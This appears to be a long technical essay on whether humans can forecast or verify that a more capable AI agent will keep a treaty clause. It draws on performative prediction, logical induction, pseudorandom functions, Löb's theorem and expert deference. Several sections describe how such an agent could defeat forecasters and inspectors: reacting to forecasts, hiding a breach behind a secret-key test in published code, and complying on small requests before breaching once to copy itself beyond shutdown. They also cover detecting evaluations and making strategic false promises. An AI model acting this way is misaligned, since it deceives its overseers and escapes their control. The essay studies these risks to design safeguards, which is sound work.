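Other results from the same autumn can be compared with beliefs that Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had written down about two years earlier but not published. He printed them unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) and gave himself one right out of four. The three he counted as wrong were ETH, the belief that no algorithm could find three numbers in a list that add up to zero in far fewer than n² steps (3SUM), and the belief that none could find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in far fewer than n³ (APSP). The one he counted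 as right was the Unique Games Conjecture, according to which approximate solutions to a certain kind of constraint puzzle are as hard to find as exact solutions to NP's hardest problems.

Two more conjectures turned out to be true, as their supporters expected. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP on November 23. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP as a warm-up for the original problem. Earlier that month, an AI proved the conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, which rules out a kind of quantum speedup. According to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), most experts already didn't believe in such a speedup.

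| Statement | Earlier opinion | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | Most experts believed it, including Gasarch | False |
| SETH | A common belief that Williams rejected | False |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | Most experts believed it, including Gasarch | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| APSP needs about n³ steps | Most experts believed it, including Gasarch | False for whole-number distances: n^2.9995 is enough |
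| Unique Games Conjecture | Gasarch believed it | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | A long-standing conjecture | True |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Aaronson and most experts expected it | True |

Gasarch stated no probabilities. If he had given each of his four beliefs 0.9, his Brier score would have been (3 × 0.81 + 0.01)/4 = 0.61, whereas someone who answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. Anyone who thought SETH more likely false than true gets a penalty below 0.25 on that statement, while someone who gave it 0.9 gets 0.81. Williams therefore scored better than the majority on the one statement here where he openly disagreed with them.

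The refutation of ETH should also have changed opinions about P versus NP, because ETH implies P ≠ NP. Suppose an expert gave P ≠ NP 98% and ETH 90%. The expert then gave a 10% chance to ETH being false, which includes an 8% chance that ETH is false but P ≠ NP still holds. After the refutation, the expert's probability for P ≠ NP should drop to 8/10, or 80%. An expert who feels as sure as before must have had a lower probability for ETH than they stated. The human side could test its own forecaster in the same way, by proving or refuting a related statement about A and checking whether the price of C moves by the amount the earlier prices imply.

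### Why seven results prove little

One success in four independent trials is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 81%, and these trials weren't independent. The same algorithm refuted both ETH and SETH, and Anthropic's improvements to 3SUM and APSP appeared in the same write-up. If Gasarch's four beliefs each had an independent 90% chance of being true, three or more would fail only about once in 270 times. If the three that failed had to be either all true or all false, they would all fail once in ten times. His three failures in one month may therefore reflect a single surprise, the arrival of AI systems that are very good at finding algorithms.

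The settled statements are also an unusual sample. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. A single algorithm refutes the claim that a problem is hard, as Fortnow noted in 2018, but proving the claim requires ruling out infinitely many algorithms. False claims of hardness may therefore tend to be settled sooner. Suppose experts assign a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 such claims, and exactly 90 are true. If researchers refute five of the ten false claims and prove five of the 90 true ones, the experts will appear to be right only half the time, even though they are perfectly calibrated. The promise that A keeps the clause on every request has the same asymmetry, because a single breach refutes it.

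Whether a forecast turns out to be correct also depends on its wording. Gasarch's belief about 3SUM was false, but the weaker claim that nobody can get below n^1.9 would have survived. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, before counting any extra overhead. The gap between theory and practice is even wider for ETH. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm behind the main theorem is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so the expectation that 3-SAT will stay hard on every input that fits in a computer has not been refuted so far. C concerns one finite run, so success at predicting what happens as n grows without bound is weak evidence of skill at predicting C.

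Forecasts of when someone will find a proof show how a forecasting record can go out of date. Lipton discusses a 2012 analysis by Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette of 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had solved 60. Their preferred model gives each open conjecture a 1% chance of being solved per year, although they warned that the process was too unstable for a firm conclusion. In its October 6 release, OpenAI solved 372 major open problems. Since that was under 10% of the problems it tried, it tried more than 3,720. At 1% a year, mathematicians would solve about 37 of 3,720 problems in a year, so solving 372 would take them roughly a decade.

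Gasarch also kept a record of this kind, which he recounts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046. He counts that as only literally right, because he had ten to twenty years in mind and the proof took months. A forecaster who sets a distant enough deadline will usually be right, much as X is always calibrated, but people who need to plan learn little from either.

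### Building a larger test

The October release could support a much larger test of AI forecasters. Researchers could take models whose training data ended before the release and ask each for the probability of every statement the release settled. They should also ask about each statement's negation, because otherwise a model that gave every published conjecture a high probability could score well if most of them were true. To show resolution, a model would have to beat a forecaster like X that knew only the share of conjectures that were true. The selection problem would remain, because the test would leave out statements that nobody has settled.

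Most of that problem disappears with programs, because anyone can settle a question about a program's output by running it to the end. The human side could collect thousands of A's smaller requests, choosing them before seeing how any turned out. The tests should be about as hard for the forecaster as the treaty request. If the human side can compute only a thousandth of A's run on that request, the forecaster should see only a thousandth of each test run.

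Even then, the tests leave out requests that would take as long to run as the treaty request, because those runs are too long to finish. The human side can partly make up for this by grouping the requests by run time. Suppose the forecaster's Brier score is 0.05 on runs that take a minute, 0.06 on runs of an hour and 0.08 on runs of two days, while always stating the overall rate would score 0.09 in each group. The forecaster's advantage then shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01 as the runs get longer, and it may disappear on a run that would take years.

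## When the agent knows how it is being forecast

The tests in section 5 assume that A acts the same way whatever the forecaster predicts. But a smarter agent may know the forecasting method and have enough computing power to run it. It could then react to the forecast, or prevent the forecaster from predicting the decisive part of its behaviour. It could also keep its promises until the occasion when breaking them would benefit it most.

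### Forecasts that change what A does

Suppose inspectors visit A's computers often when the human side gives C a low probability, and rarely when it gives C a high one. A then has a reason to keep the clause when the forecast is low and break it when the forecast is high.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right. For example, if A keeps the clause with probability 1 − q/2 when the forecast is q, a forecast of 2/3 is correct, because 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A correct forecast exists whenever the probability that A keeps the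 clause changes continuously with the forecast.

A can prevent this by changing its choice abruptly at some price. Suppose it keeps the clause exactly when the price of C is below a threshold, say 0.5. If the price is 0.3, A keeps the clause, so the right probability was 1. If the price is 0.5 or 0.7, A breaks it, so the right probability was 0. No fixed number is right. Foster and Hart note in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018) that a forecaster facing such an agent every day has a calibration error of at least 50 percentage points.

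Garrabrant and colleagues worked out how a logical inductor behaves in this position. Suppose that, for every n, A keeps the clause on request n exactly when P_n(C_n) < p, and the axioms prove that it follows this rule. To follow it, A has to compute the market's price for that day, so it needs more computing power than the market. The Paradox Resistance theorem states that

lim P_n(C_n) = p.

To see why, suppose the price fell below p − 0.01 infinitely often. A would keep the clause each time, so a trader could keep buying shares for less than p − 0.01 dollars and collecting a dollar for each. If the price rose above p + 0.01 infinitely often, A would break the clause each time, so a trader could keep selling shares for more than p + 0.01 dollars that would pay nothing. Either trader would exploit the market if it waited for each share to settle before trading again.

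Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a case where a friend with a precise brain scanner asks a person how likely they are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, that confidence is a reason to doubt it, and the reverse holds if they become confident that it is false. The person's probability ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

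### What a forecast at the threshold is worth

If p is 0.9, the price of C_n approaches 0.9, and the share of requests on which A keeps the clause repeatedly returns to about 90%. These forecasts are calibrated in the weak sense of section 5, but they have no resolution. The 0.9 also comes from A's own rule, so A could raise the price of C_n to 0.99 by choosing a different threshold.

The forecasts are even less useful for deciding whether to sign. Foster and Hart describe a forecaster who faces an agent with a threshold of 50% and announces 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The event then happens on every even day and no odd day. Anyone who groups the two forecasts finds that the event happened half the time, as predicted. Foster and Hart call this smooth calibration, and they proved that a forecaster can guarantee it against any agent, even one that sees each forecast before acting.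 But in this example, a government that signed whenever the forecast was at least 50% would sign on exactly the days when A would break the clause.

In Perdomo's example, the agent reacts much more mildly. It keeps its word one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less often if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of 0.25, about as high as any constant forecast gives. Always forecasting 0%, or always 100%, gives an error of only 0.01, because the agent then keeps its word 1% or 99% of the time. Perdomo concludes that forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome should also consider which outcome those predictions bring about.

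A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has no reason to do this. In Perdomo's example, announcing 0% earns the same Brier score as announcing 100%, although the first leads to almost certain breach and the second to almost certain compliance. Neither announcement is quite honest, since the forecaster would expect 1% after announcing 0% and 99% after announcing 100%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that scoring rules that normally reward honesty generally stop doing so once the forecast influences the outcome. For yes-or-no questions such as C, they design rules under which the best-scoring report is as close as desired to a self-consistent forecast, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

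### Hiding the forecast or making it irrelevant

The human side can't keep its forecast secret if its method is deterministic and public, because A can run the method itself, as Foster and Hart point out. Hiding the method as well wouldn't be enough for the treaty. If the human side signs only when the price of C is at least 0.95, A can infer from a signed treaty that the price was at least that high. Secrecy can protect only decisions that A doesn't see before it acts, such as the dates of surprise inspections.

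Randomisation has a similar limit. A forecaster might toss a coin to decide whether to announce 30% or 60%. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a suitable random method is calibrated in the long run whatever the agent does, provided the agent chooses without knowing the current draw. The forecaster therefore needs a physical coin, or at least a source of randomness that A can't compute. Even then, the method is guaranteed to be calibrated only over many forecasts, and the human side needs a forecast for a single treaty.

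A better reply is to remove A's reason to react. Before anyone makes a forecast, the human side could commit to inspecting on a random 20% of days, whatever the price of C. The forecast would then no longer affect how likely inspectors are to catch A. If A has no other reason to care about the forecast, an ordinary forecast can be right again. But the human side could no longer save on inspections when A looks trustworthy. It also has to stick to the plan, and A has to believe that it will.

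The human side can check whether A still reacts by varying the announced forecast at random on small requests. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) finds that such tests need fewer cases when outcomes respond more strongly to the forecast. If A keeps the clause 90% of the time after one forecast and 10% after another, ten cases of each will usually reveal the difference. If the rates are 51% and 50%, the usual statistical formula gives about 39,000 of each. A might also react to forecasts only when the stakes are high, which tests on small requests would miss.

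### What A can conceal in published code

In the hypothetical case in Section 3, A breaks the clause only on requests that pass a test too hard for any fast forecaster. Cryptography offers a way to build such a test. Alan Turing once described a small program on a Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its answer to a new number from its earlier replies.

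*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) formalized this kind of challenge. A pseudorandom function F_s depends on a secret key s. Anyone with the key can quickly compute F_s(x) for any input x. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, even if it chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The construction starts with a generator that stretches a short random string into one twice as long whose bits look random. To compute F_s(x), one feeds the key into the generator, keeps the left or right half of the result according to the first bit of x, feeds that half back in, and repeats this for the remaining bits. A 100-bit input takes 100 steps and leads to one of 2^100 possible endpoints.

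No efficient forecaster can learn to predict a pseudorandom function F_s from its record of inputs and outputs. Bogdanov and Rosen explain why in *Pseudorandom Functions*. Suppose an efficient learner could use past inputs and outputs to predict the output for a new input. One could train it on some outputs from an unknown source and test it on another. It would predict well if the source was F_s and no better than chance if the source was truly random, so it would provide an efficient way to tell the two apart. The definition of a pseudorandom function rules this out. The record may contain enough information to determine the key s, but finding the key takes too long.

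Suppose A breaks the clause whenever F_s(x) ends in ten zeros, where x is the request. This happens on about one request in 1,024. Without the key, an efficient forecaster can do no better than give every request a 99.9% chance of compliance.

Publishing A's code would solve this if the code contained the key. Bogdanov and Rosen stress that the definition makes sense only while the key stays secret. But the code could instead contain F_s's outputs on a few sample inputs, with an instruction to try every key until one reproduces them. A 70-bit key has about 10^21 possible values. A might have the computing power to try them all, while a human side that could try 10^15 keys would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. Without the key, the human side would have only the base rate to forecast from, even with A's full source code. Even a logical inductor would take a very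 long time to do better. Some trader on its list has the right key built in, but if the list runs from short programs to long ones, that trader is at least 10^21 places down and can't start trading until the inductor reaches it.

All this depends on the unproved assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist exactly when there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If P equalled NP, a fast program could find the key, and neither kind of function would exist. The refutation of ETH doesn't settle whether they exist, because an algorithm can be much faster than exhaustive search and still be too slow to be useful.

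### The limits of reading code

Rice's theorem, from 1951, doesn't need that assumption. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide from the code, for every program, whether the program has it.

"Never breaks the clause" is such a property. For any program M, we can build a new program that first runs M and then, if M halts, copies itself to an unlisted computer. The new program breaks the clause exactly when M halts. A procedure that could always determine whether a program ever breaks the clause would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

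The theorem doesn't apply directly to C, which is about one input on which A is certain to finish. For computations that always finish, it is more useful to ask whether reading the code can reveal anything that running it can't. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) considered the conjecture that it can't, at least when the reader has limited time. They couldn't settle the basic version, but they refuted a more general one, assuming that one-way functions exist. They built programs with a hidden bit that nobody can efficiently guess by running them on chosen inputs. But anyone with the code of any program that computes the same function can quickly recover the original code, and with it the bit. So reading A's code may reveal something that no feasible number of tests would show. Barak and colleagues also concluded that no general method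 can rewrite every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour.

The human side can also refuse to sign unless it understands the part of A's code that affects the clause, so it doesn't have to understand every possible program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checking procedure that rejects every program it can't analyse, though such a procedure will reject some harmless ones. A search through 10^21 keys just before a decision about the clause would be a good reason to reject A's code, even if nobody could find the key. Checking is easier with code that people wrote than with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of trained model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

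### Choosing when to break a promise

A can mislead a forecaster who relies on its record even without cryptography. Suppose a breach would end the treaty, and A values the treaty's continuation at 100 units. On 999 of 1,000 requests, A could gain at most 50 units by breaking the clause. On the remaining request it could gain 1,000, because a breach would let it make so many copies of itself that nobody could shut them all down. A therefore keeps the clause on every request except the most important one. Its compliance rate is 99.9%, but the probability that it complies on that request is 0.

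If the 999 smaller requests come first, A will have committed no breaches when the large one arrives. By the rule of three, the human side would conclude with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most 0.3%. If the large breach would cost $1 billion, that rate implies an expected loss of at most $3 million, but the actual loss will be the full $1 billion. A hundred times as many small requests would only make the human side more confident in the wrong answer. The rule fails because A chose an exception unlike all the other cases.

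Logical induction doesn't help with an exception that occurs only once. If A broke the clause on requests 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, the prices for those requests would have to approach 0, as they do for the multiples of seven in section 3. If A breaks the clause only once, a trader can gain at most a dollar on that share, so the criterion allows the market to misprice it.

The human side could stage trials in which a breach appears to yield 1,000 units. These trials are informative only if A can't tell them apart from the real opportunity. In 2026, developers found signs that some of their models could recognise when they were being evaluated.

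The human side could also avoid creating such an opportunity by giving A access to new computing power in 20 stages, with an inspection after each. If A could gain at most 50 units by breaking the clause at any one stage, no single breach would be worth losing the treaty. This works only if A can't wait and collect all 20 gains at once, and if continuing the treaty is still worth more than 50 units to A at the last stage.

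### Why A might want to be predictable

All these difficulties are worst when A wants to be hard to forecast. But if A wants the treaty and the human side won't sign it without a reliable forecast, A has a reason to make itself easy to forecast.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse this with an example in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it cheats, Bobble takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can't tell whether it will cheat, so she declines, and neither gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a closed environment and see what it will do.

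This can make both sides better off, although it doesn't remove all cheating. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would skip the $7,000 check and trust Bobble, which would then be tempted to cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts without checking, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. At that rate, a check saves Alice 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, which equals its cost. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If she could commit to checking every time, Bobble would never cheat and she would gain $18,000.

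If a check cost only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time, and Alice would still check five times in six. Easier checking therefore makes the AI more trustworthy without requiring more checks. In the treaty case, A could offer to simplify its code or pay for the inspection. But the result assumes that the AI can't find out that Alice is testing it, or can't act on that knowledge.

It also assumes that Alice learns what the AI will actually do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the AI uses private random numbers and she can learn only its probability of being honest. Here she gains $20,000 if it is honest and loses $100,000 if it cheats, so trusting it pays on average if it is honest more than 100/120 (about 83%) of the time. The AI's owner has no reason to set the probability any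 higher. Alice then gains nothing by trusting the AI and can't recover the cost of checking, so she declines again. She does better if she can also trust the AI with only part of the money. The owner then has to keep the probability at about 88% to get her full trust, and she can make a profit.

A would therefore have to do more than publish its code. Its decision about the clause would have to depend only on that code and the stated input, not on private random numbers or a key that can be found only through a long search. The part of A that makes this decision shouldn't have access to the forecast or to any sign that A is being tested. A would also have to be unable to replace that part after the signing.

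The human side would have to be able to finish the analysis, too. One design would send every action A proposes through a short, fixed program that blocks anything the clause forbids. If the human side could verify this gate, perhaps using a proof from A, it could be sure of C without predicting what A would propose. But the gate would have to recognise indirect breaches like those in section 2, and nobody knows how to write a short program that does this reliably.

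A may also have honest reasons to keep other parts of itself unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can predict your every move wins every game, and a system that guards an electricity grid shouldn't let attackers work out where it will look next. So a refusal to publish everything is weak evidence of bad intentions. It would be more suspicious if A could easily separate the decision about the clause from its secrets and still declined.

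## Relying on a stronger reasoner's conclusions and on its own account

If A wants the treaty, it can do more than make its code easy to analyse. It can tell the human side that it will keep the clause, and support this claim with a proof or defend it in a debate. A has enough computing power to finish the run and the human side doesn't, so A's opinion about C could be better than any forecast. But the human side can't retrace A's reasoning, so it needs some other reason to accept the conclusion.

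### Approving an agent without predicting it

By Vinge's Principle, an AI system that writes a smarter successor can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by the institute's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this Vingean reflection.

According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers could tell that it was trying to win because they understood how it searched through possible continuations. In formal work, the corresponding rule is to mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". The human side could try to prove a statement of this kind about A:

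For every action a, if A outputs a, then a keeps the clause.

The statement doesn't name any action, and one argument might cover them all. For example, if every action has to pass through the gate suggested in section 6, the proof only has to deal with the gate.

This gets harder as the agent's freedom grows. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general has far more room for unexpected strategies. A treaty partner that manages an electricity grid is more like the general.

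### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component suggests other actions. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a formal proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. As long as the agent's axioms prove only true statements, the expected result of its choice is never worse than the default's.

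Suppose this agent considers replacing itself with a faster program of the same design. The successor will also act only on proofs, but the agent doesn't know which proofs it will find. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. If both use a set of axioms T, then T must prove the following for each statement S about the successor's actions:

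If T proves S, then S is true.

Löb's theorem states that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T proves S. To see why, suppose T proves this implication, and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the added axiom causes a contradiction exactly when T proves S. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves S.

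An agent that trusted all of its successor's proofs could therefore prove any S, including that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so it would approve any action. Without that general trust, this line of proof fails, and the agent can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite of itself. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Fallenstein and Soares credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013).

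Too much trust also causes problems outside formal logic. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have good reason to believe that a later version will. Waiting seems harmless, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and note that it also affects a system by Paul Christiano and others that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

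One partial solution is a series of axiom systems, each of which can prove that the next one down is reliable. An agent that starts at the seventh level can rewrite itself seven times before it runs out of levels. A better solution uses an endless series in which each system can prove that the next is reliable, but only for claims that some checkable condition holds at every moment. "Up to time t, A runs on no unlisted computer" could be such a condition, so an agent might be able to approve any number of successors that keep a condition like this one.

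The humans face the obstacle if A announces that it has proved C but doesn't show the proof. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove that C is true if it is provable only if they already prove C. People usually fill this gap by believing that the axioms are consistent. That belief is enough for C, because if A were going to break the clause, a complete record of its run would prove that C is false, which would contradict A's proof.

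A logical inductor can acquire this belief from experience. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, even one stronger than the inductor's own, the inductor's probability that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows, for any computable function f. If a fast program can list a series of inconsistent systems, the inductor also learns to distrust them long before anyone finds the contradictions. The human side could therefore have grounds to accept a proof from stronger axioms than it normally uses, but it would still need to know that A had found such a proof.

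### A reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs

Two theorems describe what a logical inductor thinks of the beliefs it will hold after more computation. Let f(n) be some day later than n. Garrabrant and colleagues require that a program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The first theorem, No Expected Net Update, states that

P_n(C_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(C_n)],

where E_n is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and the difference between the two sides approaches 0 as n grows. For example, if the inductor expects the later price to be either 0.95 or 0.25, with equal chances, today's price should be near 0.6.

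This isn't yet trust. A reasoner could give C_n a probability of 50% and expect to become certain later, with equal chances of believing C_n or its negation, but also expect to be wrong in both cases. The Self-Trust theorem rules this out:

E_n[1(C_n) × H_n] ≳ p_n × E_n[H_n].

Here 1(C_n) is 1 if C_n is true and 0 if it is false. H_n indicates whether the later price is above p_n. It is 0 if the price is at most p_n, 1 if the price is higher by at least a small margin δ_n, and in between it rises steadily. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left approaches 0 as n grows. Dividing by E_n[H_n] gives a rough version that is easier to read:

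P_now(C_n, given that P_later(C_n) > p) is at least about p.

So if the inductor learned that it would later assign C_n a probability above 95%, it would now assign at least about 95%, even if its previous probability for C_n was low.

H_n has to change gradually because of paradoxical sentences. One such sentence states that the inductor's price for it on day f(n) will be below 0.5. If the later price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor shouldn't trust that price. A sharp cut-off would make the theorem false for this sentence. With a gradual cut-off, the inductor sees the later price only approximately, and it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5 when the later price is extremely close to 0.5.

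The theorem has the same limits as the others in section 3. It is also uninformative when the inductor assigns a very low probability to its later price exceeding p_n, because both sides are then close to 0.

For the treaty, the theorem's main limit is that P_n and P_f(n) are prices in the same market, so it covers only a reasoner's own later beliefs. It would give a human forecaster who was a logical inductor reason to adopt what they would conclude after another thousand years of computing, but not what A has already concluded, even if A were a logical inductor too.

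The forecaster could still learn from experience to rely on A. If A published a probability for each request and these probabilities kept proving accurate, traders would profit by following them, and the prices would move towards them. But this trust is based on A's track record, so it fails if A saves its one lie for the request that matters, as in section 6.

### Trust between one mind and another

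Abram Demski, a philosopher and AI safety researcher, is working on trust between separate minds. His mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is titled *Abram Demski* and describes one open question. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.

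Demski's broader subject is tiling. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them, when it can change itself into another agent that has them, will avoid any change that removes them. If A can rewrite itself after the signing, the published code no longer determines how later versions behave, so A's tendency to keep the clause would have to tile.

Some earlier results on tiling avoid the main difficulty by using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a program look up the output of any program, including its own. An agent is easy to trust when one can look up everything it will do. A limited tiling result also exists for agents that use logical induction. Demski thinks this line of work mainly covers AI systems that trust other AI systems when someone has specified their values exactly, and may give little insight into when people should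 trust an AI.

Demski has lost interest in solutions built on Löb's theorem and would rather prove probabilistic safety properties of a whole system than a safety statement about every action. Two papers take this approach, according to Demski's January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modification as a special kind of action with known, certain effects, while *Communication & Trust* allows every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. The second assumption is more realistic for A, since even a routine repair to a listed computer could change the program running on it.

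### When to adopt an expert's probabilities

Philosophers have studied a related question about experts in general. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle concerns a person's own future opinions. If P₀ is a person's present probability and P₁ a later one, then

P₀(S, given that P₁(S) = x) = x.

*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* limits this to claims about the outside world and says the formal sciences need different treatment. C is a formal claim, so this version of the principle doesn't cover it. The Self-Trust theorem partly fills the gap for logical inductors.

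One can also apply the principle to an expert by adopting whatever probabilities the expert has. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this fails when the expert is modest, meaning less than certain of being worth deferring to. Let M be the statement that the expert's probabilities are a particular set E. Anyone who learns M should give it a probability of 1. But an expert who isn't sure what an expert's probabilities should be might give M only 0.8, and the principle would then require anyone who learns M to give it both 1 and 0.8. A could be modest in this way if it hadn't finished calculating its own opinion.

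Under the usual repair, New Reflection, people adopt the probabilities that learning M would give the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this permits deference to an anti-expert. Suppose an adviser gives C 10% whenever C is true and 90% whenever C is false. If the adviser knows this pattern and then learns that its own figure is 10%, it can infer that C is true. Its corrected opinion is always right, so New Reflection allows people to defer to it, even though its actual figures would badly mislead them.

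Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. They call this total trust. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

This condition closely resembles the Self-Trust theorem, but a person may or may not meet it, and nobody has proved that the human side should meet it with respect to A. The condition is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result from single quantities to measures of a person's overall accuracy.

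Total trust doesn't require copying the expert's numbers. *Local Trust* gives the example of an expert who is overconfident when she states 75%, but whose decisions are still better than one's own. The same can happen with a series of small agreements with A. Suppose the human side gains 28 units from an agreement that A keeps and loses 72 from one that A breaks, so signing pays if the probability of compliance is above 72%. A states each of three probabilities equally often:

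| A's stated probability | Agreements kept | Average gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | −32 |
| 0.75 | 70% | −2 |
| 0.95 | 95% | +23 |

If the human side follows A's figures, it signs in the last two cases and gains (−2 + 23)/3 = 7 units per agreement offered. Without A's advice, it can only sign everything, losing about 3.7 units on average, or sign nothing. It would do slightly better by correcting A's 0.75 to 0.70, but A's advice is worth following even without the correction.

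### Competence, goals and honesty

These principles concern what an expert believes, but the human side learns only what A chooses to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes optimism about someone's ability from whether that person is in fact trustworthy. For A, trustworthiness requires both honesty and good goals, because A's goals may be bad even if its statements are honest.

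If A is honest and knows what it will do, the human side can rely on its answer about C whatever A's goals are. If A were going to break the clause, it would say so. Bad goals affect this answer mainly by giving A a reason to lie. They matter much more if the human side asks A to approve a complicated plan, because nobody could think of every question to ask about the plan's effects.

Competence doesn't produce good goals. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to reproduction, but they still use contraception. Similarly, A might understand exactly what the human side wanted from the clause without caring about it.

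*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) develops a total evidence account, under which a person weighs an AI's judgement together with all other evidence. Suppose the human side gives C 0.9 before asking A, and A would certainly promise to keep the clause if it was going to. Let q be the probability that A would make the same promise if it was going to break it. After the promise, the probability of C should be

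0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1q).

If q, the probability that A would make the promise even if C were false, is 0.01, the promise raises the probability of C from 0.9 to about 0.999. If q is 1, the probability stays at 0.9 and the promise provides no evidence. Greater intelligence doesn't lower q, because a clever agent that planned a breach would realise that admitting it would end the negotiations, and so would probably make the same promise. A's testimony is useful only if it takes a form that would be hard to produce if C were false.

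### A proof from the agent

A simple program can check a formal proof of C by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes the same safeguard for programs that modify themselves, requiring a proof for every modification. If the treaty included this rule, a small fixed program could reject any new version of A that came without a proof that it would keep the clause.

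The human side can check proofs only up to a certain length, its proof budget. A complete record of A's run would prove C, but checking it would take about as long as running A. A shorter proof has to use some fact that covers many steps at once, such as the fact that every action must pass through a particular gate. If A would keep the clause only because of how a long, irregular calculation turns out, there may be no short proof. In that case, A's failure to supply one is weak evidence that it plans a breach, but still a reason to ask for a simpler design.

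A weak judge can settle a disagreement between two AI systems about a calculation much longer than the judge could run. Suppose both systems run A on the treaty input, which takes 10¹⁸ steps, and report different actions. The judge asks each for the contents of A's memory at the halfway point. If their answers match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. After about 60 halvings, one step is left, which the judge can check directly. The systems can keep their messages short by sending cryptographic fingerprints of the memory.

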